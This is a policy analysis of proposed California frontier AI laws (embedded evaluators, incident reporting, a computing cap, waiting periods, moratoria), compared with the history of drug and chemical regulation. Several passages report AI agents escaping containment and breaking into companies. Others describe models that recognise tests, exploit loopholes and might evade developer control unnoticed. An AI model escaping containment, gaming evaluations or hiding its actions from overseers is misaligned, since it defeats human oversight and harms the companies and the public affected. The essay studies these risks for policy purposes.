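| Outside checks | None required | Embedded evaluators assigned by the state |
| Emergency orders | None | Issued by the Office of Emergency Services |

Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, noted that the bill would cover more companies and more of model development. A laboratory with no customers that spends $300 million a year on frontier research would have the full set of duties, which it does not have under SB 53. Research spending is harder to verify than revenue, though. A company near the threshold might record some of its research as product development, so the state would need clear accounting rules.

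**A duty to assess models before internal use** would cover the models that a company uses for research and never releases, where recursive self-improvement would start. But the company would still carry out the assessment itself, and an assessment alone would not stop it from using the model. A company could also delay the assessment by describing months of real research as testing. Legislators could prevent this by requiring the assessment before a model contributes to any research on another model.

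**Embedded evaluators.** In Illinois, a developer will choose its own auditor. Under AB 1, the state would assign the evaluators, so they could criticize a company without worrying about losing it as a client. Evaluators who work inside a company can also see problems as they develop, whereas a yearly auditor mostly sees records of them.

A company could still make the arrangement less useful by answering questions slowly, moving sensitive work to an office that the evaluators do not visit, or having lawyers sit in on every interview. Evaluators who spend years alongside a company's staff may come to share their view of what is normal, so the state should rotate them. The state will also have to find enough evaluators. In October, LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory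 audits.

**Incident reports.** Bauer-Kahan wrote the new definition to include the summer's loss-of-control incidents, and it would remove the doubt over whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. With a 24-hour deadline, many first reports would be incomplete and some would be wrong, but officials can correct a mistaken report more easily than they can respond to an attack they learn about two weeks later. The deadline will not help if the company fails to notice the incident, so the duty to report would work best with a duty to monitor.

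**Emergency orders.** The Office of Emergency Services could order a company to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about one. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), officials could also stop a model's training.

Stopping a training run is one of the less disruptive orders an official could give. No customer depends on an unfinished model, and developers save copies as they train, so they can resume after a false alarm. Withdrawing a popular model would harm its users far more. No order could recall weights that people had already downloaded, or a copy that had escaped to a computer nobody had identified.

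The office would learn of an emergency mainly from the company's reports and the evaluators, and it might have to decide within hours. It usually responds to fires, earthquakes and other disasters, and few of its staff are likely to know how to judge whether a model is out of control. AB 1 also provides for a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which could supply this expertise if the state can hire the right people. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) examined a proposed ballot measure that would instead create an independent AI Safety Commission to regulate frontier companies. A new commission would take longer to set up, but the governor would have less influence over it than over an office that reports to him.

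Mowshowitz endorsed AB 1, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems, and summarized it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". He also expected critics to call the bill regulatory capture, in which leading companies benefit from rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. He replied that the bill would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. That is mostly right, since the heaviest duties apply only to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. But the lower computing threshold would bring some smaller companies under the lighter duties, and the cost of complying with those duties deserves more attention.

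### SB 27

Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would go much further by slowing the research. Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, sponsor it. Its main limits would apply to a "very large frontier developer", defined as one that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting computing power and staff pay. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories.

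**The computing cap.** From April 1, 2027, the bill would limit the percentage of their computing power that these developers could use for frontier research, including training, experiments and the AI agents that do research. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now.

A cap on the share of computing power that a company can use for research would have a strong effect at first and a weaker one later. Suppose a company has a million chips and uses 600,000 of them for research. A 40% cap would cut that to 400,000, and the company could use the rest to serve customers or work on safety. But once it had bought another 500,000 chips, the same cap would allow 600,000 for research again. The state would have to keep lowering the percentage to keep research at 400,000 chips.

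The bill would impose a **waiting period** after a developer last changed a model's weights. During this period, the developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to make material improvements to how it designs or trains frontier models. It could still train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. The bill leaves the length of this period blank too. In the earlier example, in which research kept doubling in speed, a six-month wait would prevent each new model from helping to build the next for at least six months, though the developer could keep using its older models.

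Lifland and colleagues expect the cap to slow progress immediately, and the waiting period to matter more once AI can do most of the research. But the waiting period would also let the public use a new model before the company's own researchers could, so the company would have less reason to keep it in-house for extended testing.

From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists further computing limits, delays or limits on the internal use of models that automate AI research, and a requirement to devote a minimum share of computing power to reducing risks. The office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before it acted. According to Mowshowitz, it could potentially limit the speed of progress and even how capable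 models become.

The bill would give officials evidence through monthly public reports on what each developer's models can do, how the developer divides its computing power, and how much its employees think AI speeds up their work. These reports could be the most useful part of the bill, because no current law requires companies to tell the public how much of their AI research is done by AI, and a steady rise in the figures would give officials some warning.

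### How a company could avoid SB 27

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project about it, so their long list of its weaknesses is more persuasive. Their main concern is that the cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a company could do its research with smaller models. As training methods improve, a new model just below the threshold may well outperform a larger one that is several months old, so the waiting period might achieve little.

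They identify several other ways around the limits:

- A developer could choose the method for counting its operations, and assign different kinds of chips to different work, so as to report a smaller share for research.
- It could keep its spending on models above the threshold below $1 billion, which would exempt it from the limits.
- A startup could do AI research with the developer's newest model, without a waiting period or a cap, and the results might find their way back to the developer.

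The state would also have difficulty catching a company that gave false figures. Independent verification of the monthly reports would not start until October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap on computing power, and the regulator could not audit companies itself before then. This is the bill's most serious practical flaw and one of the easiest to fix. Verification should start at the same time as the cap.

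The Attorney General could seek, for each day of each violation, up to $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever was greater. The percentage is also still blank. If legislators chose 0.1%, a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $50 million a day for one violation. The company would be much less likely to treat that as a cost of doing business than SB 53's $1 million per violation.

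The starting date is also a problem. Most California laws take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass, and a bill needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to take effect immediately. Becker would have to win that vote within three months of the legislature's return. SB 53, a much milder bill, took almost nine months to become law.

### Should a state limit the pace of AI research?

Supporters argue that a company cannot slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at Becker's press conference, said companies are neglecting basic safety practices because nobody has the time. A limit that applied to all the leading developers would let each of them slow down without falling behind. Some people in the industry agree. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both AB 1 and SB 27, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the bills urgent,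 according to Mowshowitz.

Others who favor AI regulation are less sure about SB 27. Roon, a well-known commentator on AI, thought AB 1 seemed good but worried about limiting research to a fraction of computing power. Mowshowitz endorsed the bill but said he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, for fear that the state would carry it out badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the danger is close enough to justify that risk. Because his support depends on timing, a legislator who expects recursive self-improvement in the 2030s could accept his reasoning and still vote no.

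Foreign competition is a harder objection to answer. Lifland and colleagues hope the bill might gain "a year or so", an estimate they call quite optimistic. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. A year's delay that affected only American companies could therefore erase their lead, although Chinese developers might also slow down, because some of them learn from American models. Companies could also move research out of California. Lifland and colleagues see the bill mainly as a way to gain time for federal and international limits, which could apply to developers that California can't regulate.

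A slowdown also delays useful discoveries, including in medicine and in AI safety. SB 27 reduces the delay to safety research by exempting it from the waiting period, but the exemption gives companies another reason to relabel research. Much of what makes a model safer, such as training it to follow instructions reliably, also makes it more capable. Until October 2028, the company would mostly decide which kind of work a project was.

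The state could reduce the risk of setting the limits badly by requiring the monthly reports first. Once evaluators had verified a few months of figures, legislators would know how much computing power companies use for research and could choose the percentage with some confidence. But this would delay the limits, which would be harmful if the earliest forecasts are right.

### SB 11, SB 13 and the other bills

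KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described a package that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium, according to Mowshowitz. SB 13 appears to contain the measures other than the ban, and Mowshowitz believes it would build on AB 1.

A moratorium avoids having to choose a percentage, but the definition of self-improving AI becomes critical. Programmers at every leading developer use AI to write code, and some of that code trains new models. A ban on all such work would stop most frontier development. A ban on only research with no human involvement would be easy to avoid, because a company could have an employee click "approve" at each stage. The legislature would also have to decide what ends the ban. A fixed date would be simple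 but arbitrary, while a safety condition would require an agreed test, which researchers have not yet produced.

Lawmakers introduced more than a dozen AI bills on the session's first day, including one that would impose criminal liability on developers whose models escape human control. That bill could conflict with AB 1, because a developer that had to report a loss of control within 24 hours might give prosecutors evidence of its own crime. Companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, but their employees do, so the engineers who know most about an escape might stop talking when the state most needed their help. If legislators want both measures, they could limit criminal charges to people who were reckless or who concealed an incident, and protect those who report one promptly.

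## Can laws of this kind grow fast enough for more serious risks?

Frontier AI laws that begin with disclosure can probably grow fast enough to address dangers that build over several years and give clear warnings. They look too slow for a danger that could develop within months inside one company, such as recursive self-improvement, unless legislatures grant powers before anyone is sure officials will need them. Within 15 months of SB 53's enactment, Illinois had added yearly audits, and lawmakers in Sacramento and Washington had proposed embedded evaluators and emergency orders. But most of these measures are still proposals, and many came only after AI models had broken into real companies.

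### The case for starting small

A law that makes companies publish documents does little to stop a disaster directly, and its supporters mainly defend it for what it makes possible later. AEI called mandatory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Soon after SB 53 passed, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, described it as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. A year later, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that it was a critical first step but should not be the last.

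They reason that legislators don't yet know which safety tests and precautions work, and so ask companies to describe and follow their own. After a few years, officials can compare the companies, find out which tests caught dangers that others missed, and make the best practices minimum standards. Meanwhile, the state has had to hire people who can understand the reports, and audit firms have had a reason to train specialists. The next legislature can then amend an existing statute, with better evidence and an office able to use a new power.

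In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make a broader version of this case. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that nobody yet knows how best to govern it, and that institutions take a long time to build. They therefore want governments to acquire information, expertise and adaptable legal powers now, while avoiding heavy rules. Taxpayers, not companies, would bear most of the cost. Winter and Bullock expect that governments that wait until the risks are unmistakable will be too late to respond proportionately. A government with no experts and no information might have to choose between doing nothing and doing something crude, such as banning a whole field of research.

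SB 53's first year gives this case mixed support. The law has so far given the public little evidence about dangerous incidents. The state is gaining some expertise, as Michael Chen, one of Ziosi's coauthors, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services. But another coauthor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, to OpenAI. The companies are competing with the state for the few people who understand both the technology and the law.

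The claim that one law makes the next easier has held up best. AB 1 would amend SB 53 instead of starting again, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that June's federal draft closely followed the states' rules. SB 53 also gave legislators an official to question after the break-ins, whose answers showed them which definition to change.

### Five conditions for success

Starting small works only if five things are true:

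- Warnings come before irreversible harm.
- The law brings those warnings to officials' attention.
- Legislatures act faster than dangerous capabilities grow.
- The law reaches the developers that matter.
- Officials can use the next powers in practice.

A gradual approach needs all five conditions to hold. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The real chances depend on one another, because a law that reveals a problem early also gives legislators more time to respond. Even so, someone can be fairly optimistic about each condition and still have good reason to doubt the whole strategy.

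### Do warnings come before irreversible harm?

The break-ins of 2026 were useful warnings because they were public and alarming but apparently injured nobody. By August 24, when the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and CSIS held an event about such failures, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, had each disclosed a serious case of AI agents escaping containment. Governor Newsom asked for stronger laws less than four weeks after the event.

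Hacking is unusually likely to give warnings, because victims may notice attacks and small attacks are much more common than disastrous ones. With biological weapons, the first successful attack might start a pandemic, and the warnings so far have come mostly from tests. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. A company or a legislator can dispute that kind of warning much more easily than a break-in at a real company.

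Tests may also become less informative. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognized tests and exploited loopholes in them. Developers will probably catch a clumsy model that tries to evade their control, and learn from it, but a more capable model might succeed without anyone noticing. If a year passed without incidents, officials could not tell whether models had become safer or better at hiding what they did. Warnings about loss of control may therefore be more common now than when the danger is greatest, which is a good reason to act on existing warnings.

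A clear warning does little good if governments respond only to the individual case. Bommasani and colleagues describe how, after the Morris worm of 1988, the internet changed from a government project to a commercial network with its security flaws still in place. A 2002 study for the US military found that many more parties had an interest in the network, including service providers, governments and copyright holders. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the flaws were effectively locked in by then. Flaws in AI agents could become locked in the same way as more businesses build agents into their ordinary operations.

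Legislators can sometimes act on a forecast instead of waiting for an accident. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Stern Review, a British government study. It estimated that unchecked climate change could cost 5% of global output each year, or up to 20% with wider damage included, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%. Nobody has a comparable estimate for frontier AI, because experts disagree too much about how likely the worst outcomes are. AI policy therefore depends more on early incidents than climate policy did.

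### Does the law reveal the warnings?

In California, the reporting rules have mostly failed this test. SB 53 did not clearly require a report on any of the break-ins, and the Attorney General had to investigate to learn how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents. In November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, ARI warned that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance. It predicted, roughly correctly, that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

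A broader definition would help, but European experience suggests it won't be enough. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of code. It also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about which incidents the law covers may be part of the reason. It recommends interpreting the reporting duty according to its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

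This is the easiest of the five conditions to fix, because a clearer list of incidents and a duty to monitor for them need neither a new agency nor a scientific breakthrough.

### Can legislatures keep pace?

California took about 23 months to get from its first frontier AI bill to a law in force. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models went from first beating a small, weakly defended network to beating the hardest network in the tests in at most eight months. The institute reported the later result in December 2026 in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date".

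| Change | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| From SB 1047's introduction to SB 53 in force | February 2024 | January 2026 | About 23 months |
| From SB 53's introduction to its taking effect | January 2025 | January 2026 | Almost 12 months |
| From the RAISE Act's passage to its taking effect | June 2025 | January 2027 | More than 18 months |
| From SB 315's signing to its audit duty | July 2026 | January 2028 | Almost 18 months |
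| From AI's first win on the small UK test network to its reported win on the hardest | April 2026 | December 2026 | At most 8 months |

The comparison is rough. The British tests measure only hacking, and in the final test the models had their safeguards off, faced no active defenders and got extra access because of a setup error. California's 23 months also include a veto and a nine-month study. But even SB 53 alone took longer than the models did.

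Other measures show a similar gap. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. If task length tripled every year, it would grow about eightfold in 23 months. Models have since handled tasks that take a person well over half an hour.

The next round of lawmaking may be no quicker. If California passes AB 1 in 2027 on the ordinary schedule, it will take effect in January 2028, almost 18 months after the attack on Hugging Face. Lifland and colleagues' median forecasts for AI that surpasses human AI researchers all fall in 2027. Those forecasts could easily be too early, but relying on that is risky, because if they are right, such AI will arrive before the law takes effect.

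Politics can slow the process further. CSIS found that seemingly minor disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation. A stricter federal bill would also have to survive a presidential veto, as *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out. Even Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, told NBC News that "the states shouldn't be doing this" and that a federal approach would be best, as the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* reports.

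Legislatures are unlikely to become three times as fast, but they can decide some things in advance. A statute could require outside evaluators to examine any model that can do most of a company's AI research before the company uses it for that purpose. Legislators would debate the threshold once, and the requirement would apply as soon as a model met it. Someone other than the company would have to judge whether a model met the threshold, because the company would have a strong reason to find that it didn't.

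Legislatures can also let an agency update the rules. To address law's tendency to trail technology, which scholars call the "pacing problem", Winter and Bullock recommend definitions that officials can change more quickly than a statute. SB 1047 did this for its computing threshold, but SB 53 does not. Unelected officials could expand the law too far, and companies could challenge every change in court. For a number such as a computing threshold, those drawbacks seem small compared with waiting a year for the legislature.

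### Does the law reach the developers that matter?

The state laws reach the American companies that lead the field. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, but it also counts the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as frontier developers. A state attorney general has little practical power over the two Chinese companies.

This makes the speed problem worse. Chinese models are about seven months behind US models on average, while a new California law usually takes about a year. Even if a covered company reported a dangerous ability immediately, Chinese models could have the same ability before the legislature responded.

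Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, thinks this kind of problem is built into the technology. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin argues that governments can and do regulate the use of AI within a country, but that traditional regulation works much less well on the development of more capable AI, which happens in several countries at once.

If the law can't reach every developer, governments can still protect the likely targets. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing them at frontier developers, who cannot do it alone. This is persuasive for cyberattacks, since a hospital with well-protected computers is safer no matter which country's model is used to attack it. It is less persuasive for a model that escapes its developer's control. It is also less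 persuasive for biological weapons, because governments can't protect a population from a new virus as easily as a hospital can update its computers.

The laws still cover the companies most likely to encounter a new danger first, and a warning from one of them could help governments and businesses everywhere. For recursive self-improvement, the leading companies matter most, at least while they keep their lead.

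### Could officials use stronger powers?

California might give its officials the power to halt a model before they have the staff to use that power well. The federal government has more technical capacity, but its testing center, CAISI, has no regulatory authority. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) argues that CAISI doesn't need it, because the center could develop trusted testing methods while other officials handled licensing and enforcement. The Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. According to LawAI, that draft would also have given the center a "quasi-regulatory" role, overseeing both the companies' disclosures and their outside auditors.

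That is a small budget for the task. AB 1 would apply its heaviest duties to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research, so the center would have about as much money as the smallest of those companies spend on that research. Universities are even further behind. An expert quoted in the San Francisco Public Press article *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers* said Stanford had 300 specialized AI chips and Microsoft had 1.8 million, or 6,000 times as many. SB 53's plan for a public computing cluster could reduce this gap if the state funds it.

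Government experts can make the same mistakes as the companies they examine. The UK institute has some of the most experienced government testers in the world, and it was among the organizations that disclosed containment failures in 2026. Officials who test dangerous models should therefore have to follow the same rules on containment and reporting as developers.

Critics of SB 1047 called its requirement for a full shutdown capability technically infeasible, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For models running on a company's own computers, the state could test that claim by requiring a yearly drill in which each company shows how long it takes to stop a training run or a group of agents. Officials could also use the drill to practice giving the order, because an agency that first uses an emergency power during a real emergency will probably use it badly.

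### What happened with drugs and chemicals

American drug law grew from a weak start into one of the strictest systems of product regulation in the world. The first federal statute, in 1906, dealt mostly with impure drugs and false labels. In 1937, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the agency did not act on an application in time, the drug was approved automatically, according to the FDA's history of its first century.

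The second major change came after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of newborns abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market. In October 1962, Congress required companies to prove through "adequate and well-controlled studies" that a drug was effective as well as safe. According to another FDA account, Congress also ended automatic approval, so the agency had to approve each drug before anyone could market it.

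Supporters of gradual lawmaking can point to much in this history. Kelsey could hold thalidomide back only because the 1938 law required the manufacturer to apply. By 1962, the agency had also gained experience from about 13,000 applications. An FDA history explains that the new law drew heavily on hearings Senator Estes Kefauver had already held, so Congress did not have to invent a reform in the middle of a crisis.

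The same history shows how much harm a gradual approach can allow. The first step, from policing labels to checking safety, took 32 years and came only after more than 100 deaths. The second took another 24 years. The agency then had to revisit old approvals. From 1966, outside scientists reviewed the effectiveness of 4,000 drugs that it had approved on safety alone, according to an FDA timeline. Unlike an old drug, which a regulator can withdraw from pharmacies, an AI model cannot be withdrawn once people have downloaded its weights.

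The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which covers industrial chemicals, grew much more slowly. It left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without requiring evidence that they were safe. Before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could make a company test one of these chemicals, it generally had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that exposure was widespread, which was difficult without the tests. To restrict a chemical, the agency had to choose the least burdensome remedy that gave adequate protection. It spent a decade preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, and a federal appeals court overturned most of that ban in 1991. The EPA did not complete another ban under that power before Congress rewrote the Act in 2016.

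| | Drugs | Industrial chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Early rule for new products | From 1938, a drug could go on sale if officials did not act in time | From 1976, a chemical could go into production if officials did not act in time |
| Later rule | From 1962, officials had to approve it first | From 2016, officials had to judge its risks first |
| Years between the two | 24 | 40 |
| Main pressure for change | A disaster abroad that the United States narrowly avoided | Growing numbers of state rules, and an industry that wanted uniform ones |

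In both cases, the crucial reform changed what happened when officials did nothing. The state AI laws have not yet reached even the earlier stage, because a company can release a model without waiting for officials, and in this they resemble the drug law of 1906 more than the one of 1938.

The difference in speed probably depends largely on how visible the harm is. Doctors and parents could see what thalidomide had done, whereas a chemical that slightly raises the risk of cancer has no obvious victims. AI break-ins are more like thalidomide, and they have already led to new bills. A gradual loss of human control over AI research would be more like the chemical, and could go on for years without an event dramatic enough to change the law.

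### Would only binding limits be enough?

Governments have improved many safety laws by learning from accidents. Some people think this approach cannot work for AI, because the first serious accident might leave no chance to apply its lessons. Mowshowitz believes recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and that waiting for a federal bill is no longer credible. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that OpenAI and xAI were among the companies that backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, while David Sacks, who chairs the president's science and technology council, was dismissive. The companies' support makes the idea harder to dismiss because a slowdown would lose them money, though each would also benefit if its rivals slowed down.

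Others think that even strict American limits would not be enough unless other countries act too. Building codes and seat-belt laws protect people inside a territory, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that computing technologies and biological threats cross borders, and that individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. Beier and MacCarthy called for international rules in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (July 2026), but they also wanted Congress to act quickly.

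The best reply is that binding limits depend on the information that disclosure laws produce. A government cannot cap the computing power used for AI research until someone measures it, and no country will trust a treaty if it can't check whether the others are complying. International nuclear inspectors, for example, start from the records each country keeps of its own nuclear material. National law has also prepared the way for a treaty before. In 1978, the United States banned most aerosol uses of chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer, nine years before governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol.

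But nine years is far too long if Mowshowitz is right about the timing. The reply supports passing reporting duties quickly, but not waiting for several years of reports before drafting any limits. Legislators could enact both together, with limits that take effect only when the reports or outside evaluators show that AI is doing most of the research. Mowshowitz endorses AB 1 as well as the stricter SB 27, so the two camps can support some of the same bills.

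### Are even the current laws premature?

Critics on the other side think states have already gone too far. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, accused states of importing European-style regulation and called for a single national policy in his congressional testimony (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). He warned of harm to small businesses, economic growth and national security. Londono likewise wants light federal rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

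Their best argument is that legislators may write mistaken ideas about a new technology into law and then find them hard to remove. The computing threshold is already an example, because efficient models can stay below it. The Center for American Entrepreneurship similarly expects the Illinois audits to be inconsistent and perhaps meaningless without a trusted way to evaluate companies. Companies also have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe, which would ruin their reputations and bring much harsher regulation.

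Winter and Bullock accept that those incentives exist but think they are too weak. Competition pushes companies to move quickly, and other people would bear most of the damage from a disaster. The lack of agreed standards is also a poor reason to ask for no evidence. In 1938, Congress began requiring proof that drugs were safe, 24 years before it specified what kind of study companies had to use to prove that their drugs worked. Reviewing imperfect applications gave the Food and Drug Administration experience it could not have gained by waiting for a perfect test.

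If the skeptics are right about SB 53, some very large companies will have published unnecessary documents, and California can repeal the law. Having no law would do more harm if the skeptics are wrong, because the state would face a serious danger without reports, auditors or trained officials. This difference makes current laws easy to justify, but it doesn't settle the case for SB 27, whose cap on research would do more harm if it proved mistaken.

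### Could a weak law become a ceiling?

Governor Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to ARI. The danger is that politicians will treat it as sufficient. Georgetown University's Massive Data Institute (Georgetown MDI) warned that disclosure laws must be a starting point, not a limit.

A weak law can become a ceiling if Congress copies it and overrides anything stricter, as critics of the Great American AI Act warned. Tobacco companies benefited from such a ceiling. According to Bommasani and colleagues, they had lobbied for the mild federal warning on cigarette packets and opposed stronger ones, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones.

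It can also happen without Congress, as it did when New York dropped its ban on some dangerous releases and adopted a text close to California's. IAPP's *The new frontier* called this a remarkably rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which California's rules spread to other states.

Events since then are more encouraging. Illinois took California's text and added audits that California had rejected, and AB 1 would now take California further than Illinois. The three main federal proposals at the end of 2026 would all let states keep stronger laws. ARI wants Congress to preempt state laws only if the federal law meets a list of minimum conditions, and then only on the subjects it covers. Companies would get uniform rules in exchange for accepting strong ones, much as the chemical industry accepted a stronger EPA in 2016 partly to limit the number of different state rules.

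Legislators can also schedule later requirements in the first law. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026 with a start date of January 2028. The requirement takes effect without another vote, so a company that wants to avoid audits has to persuade the legislature to change the law. California could likewise set a date for minimum standards or outside testing to begin unless legislators vote to stop them.
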